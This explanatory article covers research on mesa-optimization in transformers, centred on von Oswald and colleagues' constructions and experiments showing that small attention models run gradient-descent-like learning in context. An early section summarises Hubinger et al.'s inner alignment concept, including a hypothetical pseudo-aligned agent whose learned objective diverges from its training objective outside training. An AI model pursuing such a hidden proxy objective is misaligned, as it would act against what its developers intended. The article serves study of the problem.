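# Von Oswald et al.'s evidence for mesa-optimization in transformers

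## Learned optimizers and how an attention layer can take a gradient step

Mesa-optimization, a term from AI safety research, is when a training process, itself an optimization procedure, produces a model that runs its own optimization procedure. When the term appeared in 2019, it described a possibility. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), Johannes von Oswald and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich argued that small versions of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, come to work this way. On their account, a transformer that gets better at a task by reading examples of it is running gradient descent on those examples within a single pass through the network, without changing its own weights. Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks. It measures the error, works out how the error changes with each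 weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

The December 2022 paper dealt with examples that came as labelled pairs. In September 2023 von Oswald and an overlapping group of colleagues published a second paper, revised in October 2024, on models that predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do. In both papers they used the term mesa-optimizer for what the models had learned. Their case begins with a set of weights, worked out algebraically, that make an attention layer, the central component of a transformer, carry out a step of gradient descent.

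### Optimizers inside trained models

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, policies) for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle, because the person who designed it did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues argue that ordinary image classifiers are generally not optimizers either, since training has tuned them to make few errors but they do no optimizing themselves.

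Training searches over a network's weights and scores them with a loss function. Hubinger and colleagues call this process the base optimizer and the loss its base objective. If the trained network also searches, for instance over plans, it is a mesa-optimizer, and whatever it scores its candidates by is its mesa-objective. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP that "mesa" is the opposite of "meta", so a mesa-optimizer sits one level below the usual optimizer, whereas a meta-optimizer sits one level above. The term applies to any network that implements an optimization process and does not imply a separate agent inside it.

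Programmers choose the base objective, but nobody writes down the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever objective gives good results on the training data, and more than one can. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things do equally well there, and they part ways as soon as the doors are blue and something else is red. The red-seeking agent is pseudo-aligned: its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not elsewhere. Closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective is the inner alignment problem. (Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want.)

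Mesa-optimization is defined by a model's internals because behaviour on the training data isn't enough to identify it. As Hubinger put it on AXRP, a model that pursues an objective and one that runs a bundle of heuristics can behave identically on that data and then generalize quite differently. Anyone who calls a network a mesa-optimizer therefore needs to explain the algorithm in its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues offer such an explanation for a modest kind of optimization, fitting a linear model to a few data points. Researchers disagree about whether that counts as search in the 2019 sense.

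### Learning from the prompt

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that meta-learning was the existing research closest to producing mesa-optimizers. In meta-learning, researchers train a network on many varied tasks until it can pick up new ones without retraining. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported a similar ability in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. If GPT-3 is given some English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, it continues with the French. The demonstrations, typically 10 to 100, are part of the input, and the model's weights don't change.

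Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from scratch as it processes the prompt or only recognizes a pattern from training. Von Oswald and colleagues argue that a transformer can learn in quite a literal sense. They worked this out for linear regression, where a textbook formula gives the best possible fit for comparison.

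### Attention without the softmax

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, each a vector of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, three matrices of trained weights turn each token into three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) describes the remaining steps. The layer scores each token by taking the dot product of its key with the current token's query. The softmax function sharpens the scores and rescales them into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then averages the values using those weights and adds the result to the current token. In models that predict what comes next, a causal mask restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it.

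Linear self-attention drops the softmax. With keys kᵢ, values vᵢ and a query q, the output is

Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · q) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q.

The right-hand side is the same sum in a different order. The bracket is a matrix that depends only on the keys and values. If we call this matrix W, the layer's output is Wq, which is what a linear model with weights W would produce from the input q. Each new token adds a term, vkᵀ, to W. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out that, apart from details of normalization, this design dates from the early 1990s. In that design, a network whose slow weights are frozen after training writes the fast weights of another network as the input comes in. So a frozen transformer can contain a small linear model whose weights change with every token. This helps explain how a transformer could learn without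 updates to its own weights, provided the changes to W are the right ones.

Without the softmax, attention is less able to pick one stored item sharply out of many, and Irie and Gershman note that linear transformers largely lag behind ordinary ones in practice. Schlag and colleagues traced part of this weakness to limited storage. Keys with d components allow at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so the stored pairs start to interfere with one another when the sequence is longer than d.

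*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention behaves like linear attention on in-context linear regression as the prompt grows without limit. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, in a similar limit, the output of a single softmax head points in the same direction as the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights. The size of the output can still differ by a factor that depends on the query.

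### One layer, one gradient step

Take a sequence of vectors s₁, s₂, …, sₜ and the task of predicting sₜ₊₁. Suppose each element is roughly some matrix times the element before it, with a new matrix for every sequence, so that a network cannot memorize the matrix in training and has to infer it from the sequence itself. The elements already in view then serve as a training set: s₁ is an input with target s₂, s₂ an input with target s₃, and so on. A linear model with weight matrix Φ predicts Φsᵢ as the successor of sᵢ. Its in-context loss is half the summed squared error over the pairs so far:

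Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖², with i running from 1 to t − 1.

This loss is the candidate mesa-objective. The base objective evaluates the transformer's weights by their prediction error over many sequences. Lₜ instead evaluates a small matrix Φ that exists only while the transformer processes one of those sequences.

A step of gradient descent on Lₜ, from starting weights Φ₀ and with step size η, gives

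Φ₁ = Φ₀ + η Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ) sᵢᵀ.

Every pair contributes its current prediction error times its input. To predict the next element, apply Φ₁ to the latest one:

Φ₁sₜ = Φ₀sₜ + Σᵢ η(sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ) (sᵢ · sₜ).

The sum on the right has the form of linear self-attention. The keys are the past elements sᵢ, the query is the latest element sₜ, and the values are the scaled errors η(sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ). This is Proposition 1 of the 2023 paper.

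The layer must still be able to form those keys, values and queries from its tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues assume that the token at position t is a stack of three vectors: Φ₀sₜ, sₜ and sₜ₋₁. The key matrix selects the third slot and the query matrix selects the second. The value matrix computes η times the second slot minus ηΦ₀ times the third, and the layer writes the result into the first slot. Because the layer adds its output to what is already there, the first slot changes from Φ₀sₜ, the prediction before the gradient step, to Φ₁sₜ, the prediction after it. This happens at all positions in parallel, each using the data up to that point. Ordinary tokens hold only one element each, so a complete network needs an earlier layer that copies neighbouring elements into one token, a step called token binding.

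For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4 contains the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the query is 4. (Doubling is only an illustration; the papers' models worked on vectors and randomly drawn matrices.) With a starting weight of 0, the model predicts 0 for everything, so the errors equal the targets. Ignoring the step size, the values are then 2 and 4.

| Pair | Key | Value | Key × query | Value × (key × query) |
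|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 → 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |

The last column adds up to 40. Multiplying this sum by a step size of 0.1 gives a prediction of 4, and a step size of 0.2 gives 8, the correct continuation. Computing the gradient descent step directly gives the same predictions. The gradient at weight 0 is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 1 and a step size of 0.2 moves it to 2. Multiplying these weights by the latest element, 4, gives 4 and 8.

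In the 2022 paper, von Oswald and colleagues had reached the same equivalence for labelled pairs, but they treated the step as a change to the labels, with the model held fixed. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, found this view unnatural and offered a plainer one. After the step, each label's slot holds the residual, which is the label minus the new prediction. The query's slot starts at 0 and ends up holding the negative of the prediction. In the example with step size 0.1, the labels 2 and 4 become residuals of 1 and 2, and the query's slot becomes −4.

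When the starting weight is 0, however, the gradient step only sums products of targets and inputs, which is also how a simple associative memory stores pairs. Irie and Gershman describe this additive update as Hebbian-like, after the idea that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. In this special case, the output is the same whether the layer is descending a squared error or storing pairs. The two differ when the network goes on to improve on its first answer, and when Φ₀ is not zero, because the values must then include the correction −Φ₀sᵢ.

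### Deeper networks and the least-squares answer

The step size of 0.2 worked because it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared keys, 1² + 2² = 5. But a trained layer uses one η for all sequences, which makes a single step from a fixed start a crude way to learn. Given the sequence 1, 3, 9, the same layer predicts 54 instead of 27, because the right step size would have been 0.1. With vectors, no single step size may fit even one sequence, since a step small enough for directions in which the data vary a lot is much too small for directions in which they vary little.

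The simplest way to use extra depth is to have each layer take another gradient step. Ding and colleagues proved that when all the examples can attend to one another, such a stack follows gradient descent exactly and converges to the least-squares solution, the weights with the smallest summed squared error. This fails under a causal mask, because the second step needs the errors that remain at every past pair after a first step on all the data. An early position can attend only to the data up to that position, so its error comes from a model updated on less data, and later positions use that error in their own steps.

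Ding and colleagues showed that such a stack converges to the results of online gradient descent, which takes examples one at a time, and that these results need not approach the best answer even with unlimited examples. The doubling sequence doesn't show this problem because every pair has the same ratio, but the sequence 1, 2, 5 does. Its least-squares weight is 2.4, a compromise between the ratios 2 and 2.5. By Ding and colleagues' equations, the masked stack settles at 2.5, which depends only on the last pair.

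Proposition 2 of the 2023 paper gets around this by shifting the repeated work from the linear model to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, ‖Φ‖²/(2λ), to the in-context loss. The minimum then has a closed formula, and the prediction that goes with it is

(Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ) x, where x solves (Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ) x = sₜ.

The bracket on the left is the gradient step from zero, with η = 1. The difficult part is x, which is the latest element multiplied by an inverse matrix. Preconditioning means transforming the data so that a gradient step lands closer to the best solution, and with the exact inverse, a single step reaches it.

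One layer of linear attention cannot invert a matrix, but it can multiply by one. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore approximate the inverse with a truncated Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1/(1 − r) = 1 + r + r² + …. Writing A for the matrix that multiplies x, a network can build up such an approximation by repeating

x ← x + α(sₜ − Ax).

The update stops changing x once Ax equals sₜ. The only difficult part to compute is the sum Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ · x), which is again linear attention, with the past elements as both keys and values and the current x as the query. The keys and values are raw data and stay the same in every layer, so it doesn't matter that earlier positions have access to less of the sequence. Each position refines its own x layer by layer, and a final layer takes the gradient step.

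In the doubling example, without the penalty, A is the number 5 and the equation is 5x = 4. Repeating x ← x + 0.1(4 − 5x) from 0 gives 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, converging to 0.8. The last layer multiplies x by 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, so the predictions are 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, converging to 8. The first prediction matches the result of the earlier single gradient step of size 0.1, and each further layer halves the remaining error. Plain gradient descent with full access to both pairs would give the same four predictions, but the construction reorganizes the calculation so that it works under a causal mask.

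The factor α is needed because without it the series for this example begins 4 − 16 + 64 and diverges. Von Oswald and colleagues let α differ from layer to layer and add a term that reuses the change between the last two approximations, much like momentum in ordinary training, which can speed up convergence. The penalty also pulls the prediction towards zero. With λ = 1, the equation becomes 6x = 4, and the prediction settles near 6.7 instead of 8. This pull reduces accuracy on clean data but helps when the data are few and noisy.

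Propositions 1 and 2 show that weights exist with which a linear attention layer takes a gradient step, and with which a stack of such layers approaches the least-squares prediction. They don't show that training finds those weights. The same architecture allows a vast number of other weight settings, some of which may predict about as well by another method, and von Oswald and colleagues chose the three-part tokens and left out the softmax to make the algebra work. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the constructions show that the space the base optimizer searches contains a mesa-optimizer. Von Oswald and colleagues had to train models and examine them to find out whether the search ends there.

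## Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch

In both papers, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks for which a good learning algorithm is known, then checked whether the trained models computed the same thing as that algorithm. In the 2022 paper they trained the models explicitly to learn from examples, and in the 2023 paper they trained them only to predict the next element of a sequence.

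### Learning regression from labelled pairs

Each task in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* used a new random linear function that maps 10 numbers to one. The transformer received 10 inputs with their correct outputs, plus an eleventh input, and was trained only to reduce its error on the eleventh. Each example's input and output were already in the same token, so the model didn't need to combine them from separate tokens.

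Von Oswald and colleagues compared their simplest model, a single layer of linear attention, with one step of gradient descent from zero weights, using the step size that worked best across 10,000 tasks. On 10,000 validation tasks, the two had the same average error and made nearly the same individual predictions. The researchers also recovered the weights of the linear model behind each prediction by measuring how the prediction changes when the query changes slightly, and these weights agreed almost perfectly.

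Different algorithms can give the same answers on familiar data, so von Oswald and colleagues ran more tests. They averaged the trained weights with the weights of their own construction, after correcting for a scaling factor that doesn't affect the output, and the averaged layer had the same error as either original. They also tested inputs larger than any in training. Gradient descent does badly on these because a step size tuned for small inputs overshoots, and the trained layer's error rose in the same way. Then they applied the layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged, but scaling each update by 0.75 made both reduce the error steadily over 50 steps. The shared failures are better evidence than the shared successes, since a network using another good regression method would be unlikely to fail in the same places.

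Transformers with standard components matched gradient descent less closely. A single softmax head could not reproduce a gradient step. Adding a second head closed much of the gap, because the unwanted terms that softmax adds largely cancel between the two heads. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers in each token, also reduced accuracy and agreement with gradient descent.

When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step, not two. Shortly before the model's error dropped, the first layer's output began to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. They took this as a sign that the first layer was copying neighbouring tokens together and the second was taking the gradient step. They could train this model only with softmax in the first layer.

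### An accelerated variant

Deeper models beat gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues found that they could account for this by adding one operation to each step. Besides updating the predictions, the layer replaces every input x with

(I − γXXᵀ)x,

where the columns of X are the inputs in the prompt and γ is a tuned number. They called the result GD++.

The extra operation evens out how much the data vary in different directions. If the squares of the data along some direction add up to λ, the operation changes that sum to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.1, for example, sums of 1 and 5 become 0.81 and 1.25, so a single step size works much better for both. In trained two-layer models, γ ranged from 0.179 for prompts with 10 examples to 0.029 for prompts with 100. These values were slightly smaller than those von Oswald and colleagues calculated to be best.

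A two-layer model that used the same weights twice matched GD++'s predictions and also passed the averaging test. To match a five-layer model with separate weights in each layer, GD++ needed a separate step size and γ for each layer, 10 numbers in total. It then reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly, but averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the error in most cases. The evidence for the five-layer model therefore comes from its behaviour, without the support from the weights that the one-layer model had.

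Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a model on sine waves, with a small nonlinear network in front of the attention layer. The trained model behaved much like a network that takes one gradient step on its output layer alone. This extends the gradient-descent account beyond linear functions, because the attention layer can fit a linear model to nonlinear features of the input.

The training objective for all these models explicitly rewarded learning from the prompt, so the researchers were more or less training for an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with optimizers that emerge without anyone intending them.

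### Predicting the next element

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, dropped that requirement. They trained transformers to predict every next element of sequences from artificial dynamical systems, which produce each state from the one before:

hₜ₊₁ = W f(hₜ) + noise, sₜ = C hₜ + noise.

Here h is the system's state and s is what the transformer receives. W is a random orthogonal matrix, so it can rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. In the simplest systems, f changes nothing and the transformer receives the whole state, a vector of 10 numbers. In the partly observed systems, it receives only 5 numbers, computed from a state of 15 numbers. In the nonlinear systems, f is a small random neural network. Most sequences had 50 elements.

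Every sequence had a new W, so the models had to infer it from the context, even though they were trained only to predict the next element.

Von Oswald and colleagues again began with one layer of linear attention and tokens that already held neighbouring elements. After training, the layer's error equalled that of one gradient step with a tuned step size and tuned starting weights. The trained matrices had the pattern of Proposition 1, their one-step construction, along with some fainter structure. The researchers reproduced the layer's outputs perfectly by fitting the step size and starting weights. They got the same match in error and the same clean weights from systems in which W shrinks the state over time, so the result doesn't depend on orthogonal matrices.

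In a transformer with six layers of linear attention, the trained matrices consisted largely of blocks close to multiples of the identity matrix. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced each block with a single average value and set everything else to zero, which left 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200. The compressed model reached nearly the same error as the original, and so did an average of the two. Although these numbers described the six-layer model almost completely, the researchers found it "difficult to interpret" as mesa-optimization and could not connect it exactly to Proposition 2, their construction for deeper networks.

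### Probing the deeper models

Von Oswald and colleagues used linear probes, which are linear models fitted to a network's activations to test whether a quantity can be read from them. They trained one probe to recover the next element of the sequence and another to recover the preconditioned input, the vector x that the layers of Proposition 2 refine step by step. Both probes became more accurate from layer to layer and as the sequence got longer.

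The probe for the next element is weak evidence of mesa-optimization, because the last layer of any successful model must contain a good prediction, and many algorithms would improve that prediction gradually across layers. The preconditioned input is more distinctive, since there is less reason for a network to compute it if it predicts by other means. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it.

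Von Oswald acknowledged this difference in a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning* (2023). He said that a single linear layer can be studied "very thoroughly", but that for deeper models "we fall back to linear probes". He also called the probe result on his slide "cherry picked". The October 2024 revision of the paper reports averages over five training runs, which partly addresses that concern.

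Von Oswald and colleagues also compared prediction errors at every sequence length. A linear model with k layers had almost exactly the same error as k steps of Proposition 2. They had tuned the step sizes to minimize error rather than to match the transformer, so flexible curve-fitting alone does not explain the agreement. But least squares works very well on these sequences, and other good methods would have similar errors. The agreement is most informative for shallow models and short sequences, where the error still depends on how the prediction is computed.

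### Complete transformers

The remaining models were standard transformers with softmax attention, layer normalization and nonlinear layers, and each token held only one element. If the theory is right, these models first have to build their own input-target pairs.

The first layer copied recent elements of the sequence into later positions. From its output at position 50, a probe could recover element 49 almost perfectly, while earlier elements were much harder to recover. In the partly observed systems, elements 46 to 49 were all easy to recover. This fits the theory, because one observation of 5 numbers cannot determine a state of 15 numbers, so the model needs at least three observations. The attention weights also supported copying. Averaged over 2,048 sequences, some heads in the first layer attended almost entirely to the current token and others to the previous one, regardless of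 the tokens' content. In models trained on nonlinear systems, probes could also recover the output of the system's function f from early layers.

A 3-layer model had almost exactly the same error as 3 steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2, and a 7-layer model had almost exactly the same error as 7 steps. But each layer probably doesn't correspond to one step, because if the first layer of a 7-layer model only binds tokens, 6 layers remain for 7 steps. For the partly observed and nonlinear systems, von Oswald and colleagues also gave the comparison algorithm the right features from the start (either a suitable number of past observations or the output of the true f), while the transformer had to learn them in training.

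Proposition 2 requires linear attention, so Von Oswald et al. also tested whether the softmax layers worked in an approximately linear way. They recorded the output of one softmax layer, trained a linear layer to imitate it, and replaced the softmax layer with the linear one. They did this for vectors of 4 to 60 numbers, always with sequences four times as long as the vectors. Once the vectors were large enough, replacing any layer after the first made little difference to the model's error. Replacing the first layer increased the error much more, as one would expect if that layer copies particular tokens.

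The replacement test is stronger evidence than a probe because it changes the computation and checks the effect. It also counts against the idea that these models work like an induction head, a circuit that finds the earlier element most similar to the current one and predicts whatever came next. That kind of retrieval needs a sharp softmax, and it gets worse as the dimension of the vectors grows, even with proportionally longer sequences, while the error of least squares hardly changes. Still, linear attention can carry out many algorithms, so the test doesn't show that the models use the one in Proposition 2.

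### The mesa-layer

If transformers need many layers to approximate a least-squares solution, a layer that computes it exactly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues designed one and called it the mesa-layer. At each position t, it uses the keys kᵢ and values vᵢ so far to find

Φ̂ₜ = the Φ that minimizes ½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ),

and outputs Φ̂ₜqₜ, where qₜ is the current query. Written out, the output is

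(Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) Rₜ qₜ, with Rₜ = (Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹.

Ordinary linear attention is the same expression without Rₜ. The layer doesn't have to invert a new matrix at every position, because it can update the previous one:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ − (Rₜ₋₁kₜkₜᵀRₜ₋₁) / (1 + kₜᵀRₜ₋₁kₜ), starting from R₀ = λI.

For the sequence 1, 2, 4 with λ = 1, the keys are 1 and 2 and the values are 2 and 4. R starts at 1, falls to 1/2 after the first key and to 1/6 after the second. The output for the query 4 is 10 × 1/6 × 4, or about 6.7, which the layers of Proposition 2 approach after many steps. Unlike ordinary attention, the layer cannot process all positions at once during training, because each R depends on the one before.

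A single mesa-layer outperformed six layers of linear attention on the linear systems. A two-layer model, with a softmax layer to bind tokens and then a mesa-layer, outperformed all the other models, including the seven-layer transformers. As the standard transformers got deeper, their errors approached those of the two-layer model. Von Oswald and colleagues count these results as further support for their theory. The support is indirect, because least squares suits the task, and a layer built to do it would do well on these sequences however the ordinary transformers worked.

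### When every sequence shares one system

The mesa-optimizer did not appear in the most informative control. Von Oswald and colleagues generated all the sequences from one fixed W and varied only the starting state. A model can then store W in its weights and has nothing to learn from the context.

One layer of linear attention now did far better than a gradient step. Deeper models also beat the optimization algorithms, and their errors were very low from early in the sequence, before an algorithm that starts without knowledge of W has enough data to predict accurately. The trained weights had less structure. Probes recovered the preconditioned input poorly, and barely better in later layers than in earlier ones. Von Oswald and colleagues reported "no evidence for the mesa-optimizers of Propositions 1 and 2".

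The control makes Von Oswald et al.'s positive results more credible. It had the same architecture and training objective, and the tests for gradient descent came out negative. This suggests that the tests don't find gradient descent in every trained linear attention layer, which one might otherwise suspect because all such layers sum values weighted by key-query products. The control also gives the probe for the preconditioned input a baseline it would otherwise lack.

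The control also shows that the architecture alone does not produce a mesa-optimizer. Training produced one when each sequence had something new to infer, but when the model could store the answer, it did that instead. In related experiments from 2022, von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer model on a fixed set of regression tasks. The model failed to align with gradient descent when the set was very small, but aligned almost perfectly when the set had more than 2,048 tasks.

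In the two 2023 settings, either all sequences share one system or each has its own. Text lies somewhere between these extremes, since grammar is common to most documents while a character's name may matter in only one. The control therefore doesn't show whether training on text would produce mesa-optimization. It also tests for only two specific algorithms, and a network could in principle optimize by some other method that these tests would miss.

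### From sequences to labelled examples

GPT-3 learned tasks from demonstrations although it was trained only to predict text. Von Oswald and colleagues looked for the same effect in their 7-layer transformers. They trained the models on sequences from linear systems, then gave them regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where each y is W times the x before it and the x's are independent of one another. This format was not in the training data, but the models' errors still fell as they received more examples.

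The transformers did less well than ordinary regression on the same examples because the token-binding step pairs every element with the next one. It correctly pairs x₁ with y₁, but it also pairs y₁ with the unrelated x₂. A sequence of n labelled examples contains n − 1 such false pairs.

Suppose the task is doubling and the prompt is 1, 2, 3, where 2 is the answer for 1 and 3 is the new question. The correct answer is 6. But binding produces the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 3. The least-squares weight for these pairs is 1.6, so the prediction is 4.8.

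In the experiment, the error rose briefly before it began to fall. Researchers have found the same early rise in large language models, where its cause was unclear. Von Oswald and colleagues fitted a plain least-squares model to the true and false pairs together, and its error also rose before it fell. This is good evidence for the combination of token binding and least squares, because the combination explains a specific mistake that a method designed for labelled examples would not make. It is also one possible cause of the early rise in language models, which may have others.

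To address the false pairs, von Oswald and colleagues inserted a separator token after each labelled example and trained only that token, leaving the transformer's weights unchanged. This reduced the error considerably. Adding a trained 20-token prefix to the prompt reduced it further, mainly on the first few examples. The models could also learn a second regression task after the first in the same prompt.

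### Language data and a narrower claim

The evidence from real text is much weaker. In an appendix, von Oswald and colleagues trained models with two and four attention layers on the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text. The first layer always used softmax, and the later layers used softmax, linear attention or the mesa-layer. The mesa-layer beat linear attention in every comparison. It did about as well as softmax in the two-layer models but worse in the four-layer ones. On the artificial sequences, it had beaten much deeper softmax models. The first layers again attended to nearby tokens, as the theory predicts. They wrote that these results are "not sufficient to make claims" about mesa-optimization in standard transformers. They tested how well a purpose-built layer performs on text but did not examine what the ordinary models compute.

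Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues made more modest claims over time. In the abstract of the September 2023 version, they hypothesized that transformers perform so well because their architecture is biased towards mesa-optimization, and they cited the language experiments in support. In the 2024 workshop abstract of *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, they kept this hypothesis and the suggestion that mesa-optimization "might underlie" in-context learning in large language models, but left out the language experiments. By October 2024 they had also removed the hypothesis from the abstract, which now describes models trained on "synthetic sequence prediction tasks".

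The narrower version fits the fixed-system control better, because the same architecture did not use the proposed mesa-optimizer there. The new abstract still ends with the broad claim that the findings explain in-context learning as a product of next-element prediction. In the body of the paper, von Oswald and colleagues limit this claim to "the settings we have considered" and describe their contribution to the work of Hubinger and colleagues as "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs".

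## Training theory, rival explanations and tests in language models

Von Oswald and colleagues found gradient descent in trained one-layer models, but researchers cannot tell from training runs alone why training produced it or when it will do so in other settings. Theorists have since proved some answers for one-layer models. Researchers still disagree about which algorithm training produces in deeper models, and about whether training on text produces any such algorithm in language models.

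### When training reaches the gradient step

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied one layer of linear attention on regression from labelled pairs. They proved that a layer with the lowest possible training loss takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, this is the plain step that von Oswald and colleagues constructed. Otherwise, each direction has its own step size:

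1 / ( (n + 1)λᵢ/n + Σₖ λₖ/n ),

where n is the number of examples and λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along direction i. With 10 examples and variances of 4 and 1, the step sizes are about 0.20 and 0.63. The layer takes larger steps where the data vary less. With unlimited examples the step sizes would be 0.25 and 1, so the formula is more cautious when data are scarce. These step sizes are part of the trained weights. They reflect the variances typical of the training data, and the layer does not work them out from the prompt.

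Training can get stuck before it reaches the lowest loss. Ahn and colleagues note that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved soon afterwards that training does reach it in the one-layer case. Ahn and colleagues proved much less about deeper models. They found critical points, where the gradient is zero or arbitrarily close to zero, that correspond to several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. One family of these points matches GD++, the accelerated variant from the 2022 paper. But the loss can have several critical points, and a critical point need not be a minimum. Ahn and colleagues' three-layer models did train to the predicted weights, but with many of the other weights held at zero.

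In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed next-element prediction in sequences that follow xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, where W rotates each coordinate (a complex number) without changing its size. The model is one linear layer whose tokens already hold neighbouring elements, and most of its weights start at zero. They proved that the trained layer performs exactly one gradient step from zero weights if the coordinates of the first element are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean zero and finite moments.

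The resulting mesa-optimizer can still predict badly. When the first element follows a normal distribution, the predictions average one fifth of the correct value, even with long sequences. In one dimension, every element has the same size as the first one, x, so the right step size on the average loss is 1/x². But the layer must use one step size for all sequences, and E[x⁴]/E[x⁶] minimizes the average squared error. For a standard normal distribution, this is 3/15, or 1/5. Sequences that start with large values dominate the squared error, and a step small enough for them is too small for most others.

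If the first element instead has a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size, the same step size suits every sequence and the predictions converge to the truth. In a third case, every sequence starts from a vector of ones, which breaks the condition on the mean. Zheng and colleagues proved that training then does not end at a plain gradient step, and in their simulations the weights looked more like a preconditioned step. Some form of gradient step therefore seems to be a common outcome for one linear layer, but whether the step is plain depends on the data. The proofs don't cover softmax attention or the token binding that complete transformers have to learn.

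### A faster algorithm

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that deeper models learn an algorithm that converges faster than gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer softmax transformer on regression with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 labelled examples. They then fitted a separate output layer at every depth to compare each layer's predictions with those from successive steps of known algorithms.

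The predictions closely matched iterative Newton's method. This method approximates the inverse of S, the matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ formed from the inputs, by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM.

Newton's method is a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the earlier doubling example, S is 5 and its inverse is 0.2. Starting from M = 0.1, the method gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.199, so its predictions are 4, 6, 7.5 and 7.97. The correct answer is 8, and gradient descent gave 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. Gradient descent halves the error at each step here, while Newton's method squares the relative error (the error divided by the correct answer).

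Between layers 3 and 9, each layer of the trained model advanced by about three Newton iterations. Some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. Fu and colleagues also tested inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the rest. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these inputs, but the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as on evenly spread data. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, showed a similar pattern, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k Newton iterations. The construction uses a modified form of attention and runs only one iteration per layer, so it doesn't explain how the trained model advances by about three.

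Part of this disagreement is about names. Proposition 2, von Oswald and colleagues' construction for deep models, also approximates an inverse matrix and approaches the same kind of least-squares answer, so showing that a transformer beats plain gradient descent doesn't refute it. The substantive difference between Proposition 2 and Newton's method is speed. Each layer in Proposition 2 multiplies by the data matrix once, so the highest power of the matrix grows by one per layer, while each step of Newton's method multiplies the previous result by itself, which roughly doubles the highest power.

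Fu and colleagues also tested conjugate gradient, which makes nearly the best possible use of one multiplication per step, and it too converged more slowly than the transformer. This is evidence against Proposition 2 as a layer-by-layer account of their model. GD++ is harder to rule out because each layer works on inputs transformed by the previous one, so the powers compound much as they do in Newton's method. In a footnote, Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work by Vladymyrov et al. in which a variant of gradient descent reaches second-order speed.

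The 7-layer transformers that matched 7 steps of Proposition 2 were trained on dynamical systems, a different task from Fu and colleagues', so both groups' measurements may be right. In either case, the algorithm minimizes squared error on the prompt, so Fu and colleagues' results challenge the label "gradient descent" more than the label "mesa-optimizer".

### Prompts designed to fool the model

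Good regression algorithms tend to give similar predictions on ordinary data, so Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, compared how models and algorithms respond to altered prompts. They changed examples in a prompt to force a model to output a number they chose, then gave the same prompt to other models and algorithms. If two systems run the same algorithm, a prompt that works on one should also work on the other.

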